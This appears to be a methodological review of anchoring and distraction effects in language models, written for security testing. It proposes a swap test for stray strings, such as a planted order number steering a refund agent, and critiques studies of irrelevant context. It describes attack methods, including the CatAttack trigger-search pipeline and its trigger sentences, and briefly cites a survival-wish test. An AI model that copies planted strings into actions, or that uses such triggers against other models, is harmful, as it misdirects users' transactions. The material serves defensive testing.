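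Research on mental effort and anchoring gives conflicting results. If adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, distracting people with a second task should strengthen anchoring. *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2022) reports three replications with 653 participants, which found robust anchoring but no evidence that a second task, a warning about the bias or a person's enjoyment of hard thinking changed it. However, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports that a second task did strengthen anchoring in the experiment with 1,968 participants.

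The selective accessibility theory instead attributes anchoring to memory. To decide whether Everest is higher than 45,500 feet, people consider the possibility that it is about that high, which brings to mind facts that suggest great height. Those facts then influence their estimate. This would explain why a number in a phone's name has little effect, since nobody considers whether it is the answer. But according to FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, Harris and colleagues failed to replicate one of the theory's key results in 2019. Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified.

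Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor distorts the scale on which people answer, while their impression of the object stays the same. After someone has considered a weight of 2,000 pounds, 500 pounds may seem light, so they choose a larger number for an animal that seems just as heavy as before. This proposal fits the weak effects of anchors from a different dimension, which wouldn't distort the relevant scale. However, the Open Anchoring Quest paper cites contradictory findings, including Štěpán Bahník's 2021 paper, *Anchoring without scale distortion*.

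Finally, people may treat the anchor as information. Participants asked whether Chicago has more than five million inhabitants could reasonably take the number as a hint, since the experimenter might have had a reason for choosing it. This explanation fits the weak effects of random and incidental numbers especially well. It can't explain the anchoring that some studies have reported with numbers people knew to be random, though no such effect appeared in the wine experiment.

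### Comparing people with language models

In people, a number that is merely present has little effect on the final answer. In all five language models tested by Niu and colleagues, mentioning a random word raised that word's average score. The human experiments recorded only final answers, while the entrainment experiments recorded the scores of answers that the model would almost never give. The results therefore don't establish that models are more easily distracted than people.

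The human studies can't rule out a tendency to copy that is as small as typical random-word entrainment. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, a random word had an average probability of about 0.35% after one mention. If the phone's name led 0.35% of participants to give the number in it as their estimate and didn't affect anyone else, the average estimates for the P97 and the P17 would differ by about 0.3 percentage points, a $d$ of roughly 0.01. That is well within the interval from the large replication.

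Anchoring also differs from copying in its result. The people who saw 65 on the wheel gave a median estimate of 45, so most of them did not repeat the anchor, whereas entrainment favors the exact token that appeared. In a numerical test, a few exact copies and many small shifts can change the average by the same amount, but the difference matters for security because an attacker who plants an account number gains only if the agent copies it exactly.

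Relevance also seems to affect people and language models differently. It strengthens anchoring in people, but in the largest Cerebras-GPT model, an irrelevant sentence produced a larger entrainment shift than either a related fact or a false statement about the query's subject.

Even a close match between human and model anchoring would not show a shared cause, because psychologists have not established the mechanism in humans. Models also learn from text written by people, which may contain anchored estimates and descriptions of anchoring experiments. A model could reproduce the human pattern from that text without any similar process. Researchers have to establish the cause in models directly, through experiments such as Owusu and colleagues' study of irrelevant numbers.

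The human research is more useful as a guide to designing tests. It shows that each kind of context needs its own test, and that a null result is more convincing when the same experiment detects an effect already known to exist. It also shows that smaller effects require much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations between two groups, an experiment needs about 175 people in each group. For a difference of 0.04, it needs nearly 10,000 in each. Running 20,000 prompts through a language model costs less than recruiting that many people, so researchers can detect effects that are far too small to matter. They therefore need to decide in advance how large an effect would be a security problem.

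## Designing a controlled test for language models

A tester can check whether stray text can steer a model towards a chosen target by putting one of two strings, chosen at random, in the context and seeing whether the output follows the string. Several studies of anchoring in language models use a version of this swap test. But they usually tell the model to consider the number they insert, and they measure shifts in its estimates instead of exact copies of the number, so they don't show whether stray text can steer an agent towards a chosen target.

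### The swap test

Suppose a customer asks an agent for a refund on order 48213, and the customer's record also lists orders 51907 and 36482. The tester adds a footer to the record that reads either "Form 51907" or "Form 36482", chosen at random for each trial. If $A$ is the first of these numbers and $B$ the second, the effect on $A$ is:

$$E_A = P(\text{output } A \mid A \text{ placed}) - P(\text{output } A \mid B \text{ placed})$$

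If the agent refunds order 51907 in 1% of trials when the footer contains that number, and in 0.1% when it contains the other number, $B$, the effect is 0.9 percentage points. The same trials also give the effect on $B$. Averaging the two effects balances out any tendency of the model to choose one number over the other.

A more obvious design, comparing a footer with no footer, also measures the effect of adding any footer at all, which makes the prompt longer and might confuse the model. Suppose the agent refunds order 51907 in 0.1% of trials without a footer and in 1% with either footer. The comparison with no footer gives a difference of 0.9 percentage points, while the swap test, which compares the two footers, gives zero. Zero is the right result for security, because neither footer directs the refund to the order it names. Trials without a footer are still useful for measuring reliability.

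If the model's scores are available, the same comparison also works on the log-odds between $A$ and $B$, which can reveal a small shift in far fewer trials.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar design for agents that search for information. In one example, an agent searches for the director of an invented symposium. Its first page of results always contains the same three documents: one naming the right person, one the wrong person and one neither. The two groups of runs differ only in the order of the first two documents. Each document has a fixed label, so the researchers can classify what the agent opens without interpreting any text. But the documents make relevant claims, so this design tests the effect of order, not of irrelevant text.

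### The procedure

A full test has seven steps:

1. Write down the hypothesis, the primary measure and the smallest effect that would matter. For the refund agent, the measure could be the share of trials in which the refund tool receives the number from the footer.
2. Collect many items, each a separate task with its own correct answer and its own pair of strings. Include tasks on which the model is nearly undecided. Set some items aside for step 7.
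3. Build two contexts for each item that differ only in the string.
4. Assign the strings at random, and shuffle the order of the calls so that both versions run over the same period.
5. Run each call in a fresh session and keep the complete output, including refusals and malformed answers.
6. Compute the effect within each item, then average over the items.
7. Repeat the analysis, unchanged, on the items set aside in step 2.

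Step 1 matters because testers can easily try many prompts and keep the one that works. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports an anchoring experiment run in 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above one. A researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse by choosing which versions to publish.

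Vaccaro proposes preregistration for experiments on language models. The plan would list the exact model version, the settings, every prompt in full, the rules for retries and refusals, and the number of wordings tried during development. Horton and colleagues objected in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try many prompts without disclosing them. Publishing the code lets others rerun the final prompt but doesn't reveal the ones that failed.

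An operator testing its own agent has more reason to worry about fooling itself than about fraud. The items set aside in step 2 help prevent self-deception, because a wording that produced an effect on the first items by luck will probably fail on new ones. Rerunning the original items with more samples doesn't provide this protection, because it only makes the result for those items more precise.

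Refusals need their own category in step 5. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic psychology experiments on language models and initially counted refusals as unreadable answers, because the software did not recognize the curly apostrophes in them. In an experiment on favoritism between groups, the refusal rate ranged from 0% to 24% across conditions. Dropping those trials would have removed very different shares of the answers from the conditions being compared.

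### Matching the two contexts

A swap test isolates the identity of the string only if the two contexts match in other respects:

| Control | Alternative explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| Equal length in tokens | One prompt is longer, or one string is easier to copy in full |
| Same format | One string looks more like a valid argument |
| Same position | One string is closer to the request |
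| Similar frequency in ordinary text | The model favors the more familiar string |
| Different first tokens | Placing $B$ also promotes the beginning of $A$ |
| No instruction | The model is obeying the text |
| No relevant claim | The model is using the text as evidence |

A control string has to match the text it is compared with in tokens, not characters, because different models split the same text into different tokens. In their slot-machine experiment, Owusu and colleagues paired each number with a control string of X's that had the same token length for the model being tested. They also averaged each behavioral result over 20 random orders of the answer options, because models can be biased toward particular letters or positions.

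Because the experiment included both a low and a high number, its results can also serve as an approximate swap test. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the low number lowered the average answer by 14% of the range of options, and the high number raised it by 20%. Replacing the low number with the high one therefore shifted the average answer by about 34% of the range. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same replacement shifted it by about 9%. These are average shifts, so they don't show how often each model chose the planted number.

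A separate condition should tell the model to consider the string, for example by asking whether "Form 51907" applies to the request before the agent issues the refund. Here too, the instruction should be worded identically for both strings. Human anchoring depended heavily on whether people were told to consider the anchor, so averaging the two conditions together would be misleading. Telling the model to consider the string also checks whether the test can detect any influence.

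In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models separately on numbers they were asked to consider and numbers that were incidental. In 60 questions, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number. Another 40 questions followed a statement containing an unrelated number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight. GPT-4o's answers met the researchers' criteria for anchoring on 37% of the comparison questions and 13% of those with an unrelated number. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 48% and 68%.

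This looks like evidence that stronger models ignore incidental numbers, but the scoring doesn't support that conclusion. For considered numbers, Huang and colleagues compared a high anchor with a low one. For incidental numbers, they compared an anchor with no anchor and measured the average absolute difference between answers:

$$R = \text{mean}\left|\frac{v_{\text{anchor}} - v_{\text{original}}}{v_{\text{original}}}\right|$$

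A question counted as anchored if $R$ exceeded 0.2 and a t-test showed a significant difference. Since $R$ does not measure direction, an answer that moved away from the slot machine's number counted as much as one that moved towards it.

Random variation also raises $R$. If a model's repeated answers have a standard deviation of 20% of their average, two answers to the same prompt will differ by about 23% on average. That is enough to pass the threshold, and with 100 pairs even a small shift in either direction can be statistically significant. Small models may simply give more variable answers, which would raise their $R$. A swap test would compare "stopped on 114" with "stopped on 7" to check whether the larger number produces larger estimates.

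Huang and colleagues also say their curation produced questions that "effectively elicit anchoring effects". If they selected questions partly because they elicited anchoring, the percentages overstate how common anchoring is in ordinary questions.

### How many trials

Suppose the agent refunds order 51907 by mistake in 0.1% of trials, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 1%. For two groups of independent trials, the usual approximation for the number needed in each group is:

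$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. For a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the first factor is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2 = 7.84$. The result is:

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.000999 + 0.0099)}{0.009^2} \approx 1{,}055$$

This approximation is rough at such low rates because it assumes that the counts follow a bell curve, but the group with the lower rate would contain only about one mistaken refund. An exact calculation gives a power of about 78%, so the approximation's error is small here. A wrong guess about the agent's usual error rate matters more. If that rate is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, each group needs about 1,460 trials.

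The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated runs of one item are not. If the model is nearly undecided on a task, many of its runs may go wrong, while an easy task may never produce an error. With $m$ runs per item and a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same item, the tester has to multiply the number of trials by:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For ten runs and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The value 0.3 is only an example, and a pilot study could estimate the correlation for a particular agent.

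| Runs per item | Multiplier | Trials per group | Items per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2,321 | 464 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3,904 | 390 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 32,389 | 324 |

More runs per item reduce the number of items needed, but never below about 317 at this correlation. If new items are easy to write, adding them is better than adding runs. The table assumes different items in each group. Running every item with both strings usually requires fewer items, because comparing the strings on the same item removes differences between items from the comparison.

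In the extreme case, repeating a prompt adds no information because the model always gives the same answer. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a study of pricing decisions, reports that several models gave identical answers on every run. A thousand runs of such a model on one prompt count as a single observation.

Small tests can't rule out rare failures. In an experiment on conformity, Bose found no errors in 120 trials under several conditions and reported an upper limit of 3.1% for the true error rate. For an agent that handles thousands of refunds a day, even a 1% error rate could be serious. With no errors in 1,055 independent trials, the upper limit would be about 0.3%.

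### Famous questions and invented ones

A model tested on Tversky and Kahneman's question about African countries in the United Nations may reproduce the published result from memory. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Its current version uses the original question only to check the method and excludes it from the rankings. But all of its other questions also concern shares of United Nations members, such as Asian or French-speaking countries, and half of those tests reuse the original anchors, 10 and 65. A memorized pattern could therefore carry over to the other questions.

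Valencia-Clavijo compared high and low numbers in otherwise identical prompts, as a swap test requires. With the original pair of numbers, the median shift across the six models was about 7 percentage points for a 55-point difference between anchors, an index of 0.13. But every prompt also included a question about whether the true share was above or below the number, so the study provides no evidence about incidental numbers.

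Its statistics are less convincing. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo scored 101 possible answers, from 0% to 100%, and ran a t-test that treated each answer as a separate observation, although all 101 scores come from the same pair of prompts. Scoring the answers in tenths of a percent would give 1,001 observations and probably much smaller p-values without any new experiments.

Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges that the scores aren't independent, but still uses the p-values as weights when ranking the models. The ranking also includes Banzhaf values, which measure how much one part of the prompt changes an answer's log-probability, averaged over every combination of the other parts. The p-values for the Banzhaf values also treat the 101 answers as independent observations.

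Tests based on another famous experiment suggest that memorization is a real danger. Solomon Asch showed that people sometimes agree with a group that is obviously wrong about the length of a line. Bose gave language models the same kind of task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't mention the experiment, but did so in 83% of trials when the prompt named it. Llama 3.3 70B, told about the experiment and given an agreeable personality, followed the group in 46% of trials with the original lines and 4% when invented symbols replaced them.

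Invented content creates a different problem in tests of anchoring. Bose found that the median anchoring index for gpt-oss-120B was exactly zero on general-knowledge questions, where the model gave the answer it knew. On invented quantities the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. But the anchor was the only information it had about those quantities, and Bose points out that using it may have been reasonable. Questions about things the model partly knows would distinguish reasonable use of the anchor from bias, but Bose did not test any.

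The refund task avoids both problems. The model can't have memorized the customer's orders, and it doesn't need to guess, because the right number is in the request. A security test should use similar items, with the correct answer in the context and invented details around it.

### Irrelevant numbers in current models

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence on newer models. For each of 50 factual questions, Jhang set the high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor at the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributed the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator, and another attributed the same anchor to a reliable source. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the number from the effect of its apparent relevance.

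Supposedly random numbers had little average effect on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120B and 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that ran without a reasoning phase. Jhang calculated the index on a logarithmic scale, so 0.95 means that the high anchor, which was 2.25 times the low one, produced estimates about 2.15 times as large. An index of 0.04 means the estimates differed by only about 3%.

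The effects in stronger models may be small partly because these models can already answer the questions. Before the main experiment, Jhang checked whether the models could answer a set of trial questions and, based on the results, treated the anchoring comparisons for GPT-6.1 Sol and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash as descriptive rather than as formal tests. A model that can recall a mountain's height doesn't need an anchor to estimate it, but a stray number might still affect its choice between two unfamiliar account numbers.

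Jhang's prompts also asked whether the true value was higher or lower than the random number, so the model had to consider the number even though it was irrelevant. The experiment did not test numbers that merely appear in the prompt, which would be closest to a number in a page footer.

### Longer reasoning and restating the anchor

Many agents run on reasoning models, which produce intermediate text before they answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether more reasoning reduces six biases known from human psychology, using 12,350 calls to seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand pulls an estimate toward it, was the only bias that clearly appeared in the same direction as in humans. The number moved answers by an average of 16% of the answer scale, and the effect was positive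 in all seven models. The effect did not reliably shrink when the models reasoned for longer.

That conclusion covers a fairly narrow range of reasoning. Kraishan requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at all three. Claude's average rose only from 437 to 620, and DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore analyzed the number of tokens the models actually used, since grouping results by requested limit would have treated several nearly identical conditions as different.

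The anchoring result also rests on only five items. Kraishan sampled each item ten times per condition and correctly ran the statistical test on the five item averages. The average effect was still significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.037, but five items are too few to show how the effect varies across tasks, no matter how many times each is sampled.

The items come from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin et al., 2024). Its anchored prompts instruct the model to first evaluate the quantity relative to a given number, while its control prompts omit both the instruction and the number. The 16% shift therefore combines the effects of the two, and it concerns an anchor the model was told to consider. The benchmark also doesn't test a second number in the same prompt, so it can't show that the answer depended on the particular value.

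Kraishan also tested a simple countermeasure, telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring on all five items, but only by an average of 1.5% of the answer scale, or about a tenth of the original effect. The result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). A two-sided sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, can't produce a p-value below 0.0625 with five items, even if all five change in the same direction.

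Another reason not to rely on restatement against planted strings is that restating "Form 51907" puts a second copy of the number into the context just before the agent acts. Kraishan measured choices on a numbered scale, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra copy makes an agent more likely to put the number into a tool call. A swap test with and without the restatement instruction could show whether it does.

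### Null results and changing models

A study should report null results as prominently as positive ones. Jhang preregistered 45 tests on several biases and reported all of them. Thirty-three found no significant effect, and one more lost its significance after an adjustment for missing answers. Of the remaining 11 effects, only one was clearly larger than the smallest effect that Jhang had decided would matter. Reporting only those 11 would have given a very different impression. But as Jhang notes, a test that finds no significant effect does not show that there is none. Ruling out an effect large enough to matter requires the whole confidence interval to lie below the smallest effect of concern.

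Model versions are harder to control, because a provider can change a model's behavior without changing its name. Jhang recorded the identifiers of the requested models but could not verify which versions the providers ran. One Gemini configuration also had to run in two periods. The questions weren't randomly divided between them, so any difference in results between the periods could come from the questions, the date or a change to the model.

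Shuffling the calls, as in step 4, spreads such a change over both strings, so it doesn't create a false swap effect. The tester can also run the same small set of prompts at the beginning and end of the experiment. If the answers differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the average may combine results from two different models.

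## Testing whole tasks with irrelevant material added

Irrelevant material in a prompt often makes language models, including reasoning models, get whole tasks wrong. But most of the experiments that found this measured only accuracy, so they can't show whether the model copied the added text.

Suppose an agent has to add up three items on an invoice, costing $50, $60 and $90, and the page also advertises 20% off next month's order. The right total is $200, but the agent could go wrong in at least four ways:

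- It copies the number from the advertisement and answers 20.
- It reasons about the advertisement as if it applied to this invoice, and answers $160.
- It loses the $50 item among the surrounding text and answers $150.
- It misreads the task as a question about next month's saving and answers $40.

Only the first is entrainment. The second also gives an outsider some control, since an advertisement for 30% off would produce $140, but that control works through the meaning of the text. An accuracy score does not distinguish between the four mistakes.

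### Near-matches and random text

In January 2026 Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, introduced NoisyBench, which combines 11 existing tests of retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They ran 2,766 examples under four conditions: with nothing added, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a near-match. A near-match is text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The average scores for five of the seven models were:

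| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Near-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

For each of the seven models, near-matches lowered the average score the most, but the effect depended on the task. On one set of questions that require combining several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0 with nothing added, 81.0 with a random document and 33.0 with a near-match. On problems from a mathematics contest, it scored slightly higher with a near-match (83.2) than with a random document (81.3).

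The averages are harmonic means, which give the lowest scores the most weight and so exaggerate some of the falls. The reported 80.6% drop for the 8B model is due in large part to one test of retail customer service, where its score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The model's arithmetic mean fell from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the arithmetic means are 80.2, 74.2, 67.3 and 57.0, so the order of the conditions stays the same.

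Lee and colleagues also conclude that random text alone can undermine a model's alignment. Their main example is Gemini's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on a test of social bias, but their results list 60.5 as the score with near-matches, not random text. The score was 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with random chats. A test of whether models express a wish to survive supports the claim better. On that test, a random chat lowered Gemini's score from 84.4 to 53.7, while a near-match lowered it only to 82.5. A chat history contains other people's requests, so the model may have misidentified its task.

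Longer prompts could also explain some of the harm, but two later studies suggest that resemblance matters more than length. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (September 2026) describes a retrieval task with 50 distractors that varied how many were easy to confuse with the target. The model was right in all 15 trials with no confusable distractors, in 10 with one, in 5 with two and in none when all 50 were confusable.

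Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, tested logic puzzles in June 2026 by adding up to 20 rules that shared terms with the real ones but couldn't affect the conclusion. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 50.3%. Adding about 600 tokens of filler instead cost it only about one percentage point. Stronger models lost much less:

| Model | No added rules | 20 added rules |
|---|---|---|
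| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 50.3% |

Each percentage comes from 576 puzzles, so Gemini's drop in accuracy amounts to five more errors, which could be chance. The only permitted answers were "true", "false" and "unknown", so a model couldn't give an added rule as its answer. The drops must therefore come from earlier in its reasoning.

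Some fairly small models also stay accurate when irrelevant rules are added. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026), Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-27B solved every four-step puzzle even with 128 irrelevant rules in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 90% with 32 irrelevant rules, and that of the 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64. Operators can't infer a model's robustness from its size or reasoning ability, because the results don't follow either.

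### When the added text might be relevant

A model that uses added text isn't necessarily distracted if a sensible reader would have used it too. In 2024 researchers at Apple added seemingly irrelevant statements to school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a blog post, describes a partial replication in March 2026. Apple hadn't released its statements, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote similar ones for 945 problems, and a model from another company judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. One rejected statement mentioned how much the bags in the problem had held last season, which a reader might take as a correction.

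The experiment reproduced the large drop on the unfiltered problems. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points on the 117 problems that passed the filter, and none of these losses was statistically distinguishable from zero. But 117 problems are too few to rule out a loss of a few points, and the filter may have removed the most tempting distractors along with the ambiguous ones. The two models used to judge relevance also kept very different shares of the statements, 12% and 36%, though the losses were near zero with either model's selection.

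Ambiguity probably can't explain all the errors of smaller models. In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Dipta and Kar (2026) added irrelevant statements to mathematics problems in Bangla and had a native speaker with mathematical training check that the answers hadn't changed. Ordinary models of 3B to 12B parameters lost between 3 and 41 percentage points of accuracy. The most harmful statements gave the same kind of quantity as the problem, but for a different person or place. Some readers might still think a statement is relevant even if it doesn't change the answer, but the check should have caught the most ambiguous ones.

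The layout of a prompt can also make useless text look useful. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model published in November, describes a test in which four solved questions come before the real one. In one version of the prompt, every question comes with documents, but only the documents for the solved questions contain the answers. Accuracy was 30% to 40% lower, in relative terms, than without documents, and training on similar examples reduced the loss to 10%. Some of the errors may come from the model following the pattern in the solved questions, where the answer is in the documents.

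### Errors that begin in the reasoning

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark that can detect whether irrelevant material entered a model's reasoning. A program generates a network of quantities, such as the numbers of shops on different campuses, and marks which depend on which. It then chooses a path of two to five steps that leads to the answer, adds 1 to 15 quantities that aren't on the path, and turns the network into a word problem.

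Because the program has the correct path, it can score each solution in three ways. Step accuracy requires every calculation to be right. Path accuracy requires only that the model used all the necessary quantities and no others. Answer accuracy depends only on the final number.

On five-step problems, raising the number of irrelevant quantities from 1 to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. Each figure comes from 100 problems. Final-answer accuracy fell less, so the added material caused wrong answers less often than these drops suggest. Of step, path and final-answer accuracy, path accuracy is the most relevant for finding the cause, although a model fails it even if it calculates an irrelevant quantity and then ignores it.

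Yang and colleagues report that the error rate grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors, $E \propto m^{\delta}$, and that Grok's exponent rises from 0.11 for two-step problems to 0.49 for five-step ones. The second exponent doesn't fit Grok's step accuracy, because it would multiply the errors by 3.8 between 1 and 15 distractors, but they rose only from 57% to 81%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.13. The finding that distractors do more harm in longer problems may well be right, but the exponents are a poor basis for predictions.

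*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, August 2026) reported a larger experiment with 60 graduate economics problems and 38 models. Each problem appeared with and without a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but wasn't needed. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points (95% interval about 7 to 18), and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

| Type of model | Number | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with it | Loss in points |
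|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection. The losses don't differ significantly, but the experiment can't rule out modest differences, and the conclusion also depends on the measure. With the passage added, the models that reason by default lost 17% of their correct answers, and the models with no reasoning mode lost 31%.

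The passage seems to have harmed the reasoning itself. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell by 12 points and the share with correct answers fell by 13. If models had reasoned correctly and then copied a stray number at the end, only the share with correct answers would have fallen. However, the experiment compared problems with and without the passage, so the drop also includes any effect of making the problem longer.

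When the passage was present, models without a reasoning mode were wrong more often but became slightly more consistent across five repeated attempts. Models that reason by default became slightly less consistent. An attacker would prefer consistent mistakes because they are easier to plan around, but both changes in consistency were under 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### More reasoning can help or hurt

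Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that some models do worse on a trivial counting question, whose answer is always two, when they reason for longer. They told the model, for example, that the user has an apple and an orange, added one to five distractors, such as statements about probability, and asked how many fruits the user has.

Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier. In the reasoning that Gema and colleagues examined, models sometimes considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors.

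The evidence that longer reasoning caused the errors is stronger for Claude than for DeepSeek. In one experiment, Gema and colleagues asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In the other, they sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. Claude got worse with longer reasoning in both, but DeepSeek's performance fell sharply only in the second. The second experiment is weaker evidence of causation because a confused model may reason for longer, so long reasoning could be a symptom of the error.

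In another version of the test, Gema and colleagues worded the trivial questions like famous mathematical paradoxes, and o3 did better when the prompt contained more distractors. They suggest that o3 treated the trivial questions as hard problems because the wording was familiar, and that the distractors made the wording less recognizable.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini and found that the success rate of many attacks, though not all, approached zero as the models reasoned for longer. In the arithmetic tests, the attacker controlled a marked block of text that the prompt instructed the model to ignore. Claude and DeepSeek received no such instruction about the distractors in the fruit question, which may partly explain why the results differ. Longer reasoning gives a model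 more chances to apply an instruction to ignore certain text, but also more chances to find a use for irrelevant text if there is no such instruction.

### Finding triggers on a cheaper model

An attacker would ideally have a single sentence that causes errors on any question. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for such sentences, which they call triggers, with a method named CatAttack:

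1. They gave 2,000 mathematics problems to DeepSeek V3, a model that is cheaper to run than a reasoning model, and kept the 1,618 it answered correctly.
2. GPT-4o added text before or after each problem, V3 answered, and another model judged the answer. GPT-4o revised the addition up to 20 times until V3 made a mistake.
3. This produced 574 successful attacks, or 35% of the problems.
4. They gave the 574 modified problems to DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, which got 114 wrong.
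5. They checked by hand whether those problems had kept their meaning and whether R1's answers were really wrong.
6. They chose three triggers that didn't depend on a particular problem and tested them on a sample of 225 problems.

The early success rates are hard to interpret because some of the errors may have occurred by chance. If V3 had a 2% chance of error on every attempt, whatever the added text, 20 attempts would produce at least one error on 33% of the problems. V3's actual error rate may have been lower. Repeating the unmodified problems up to 20 times would have shown how many successes to expect by chance.

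The reported transfer rate of 20% also includes false successes. In the manual check, only 60% of the modified problems had kept their meaning, and R1 was wrong on about 80% of those. If these percentages apply to all 114 problems, about 55 attacks truly transferred, which is just under 10% of the 574.

In the final test, Rajeev and colleagues reported each trigger's effect as a multiple of the model's usual error rate:

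| Trigger | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| A remark that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

According to the paper's abstract, the remark about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. If the results are in the same order as the paper's list of triggers, as assumed in the table, the remark had no effect on R1 and a small effect on the other model. The question about 175 doubled R1's errors, but it suggests an answer, so it is not irrelevant in the same sense.

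R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about 3 problems in 225 to about 10. Tripling such a small rate can sound more alarming than the number of extra errors justifies. In the economics experiment, the error rate rose by a factor of only 1.3, from 41% to 54%, but the passage caused about 12 extra errors per 100 problems, compared with 3 for the combined triggers.

The combined figure is also inflated because it counts a problem as a failure if any of the three triggers produced an error, which gives the model three chances to go wrong. If the triggers had no effect and errors were independent, the expected rate would be:

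$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

This is almost all of the reported 4.5%. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the same calculation gives 8.2%, slightly more than the 8.0% that Rajeev and colleagues observed. Errors on the same problem are correlated, so triggers with no effect would probably produce a lower failure rate than this calculation gives, and some of the rise may be real. A fair baseline would count a problem as a failure if the model answered the unmodified version wrongly in any of three runs.

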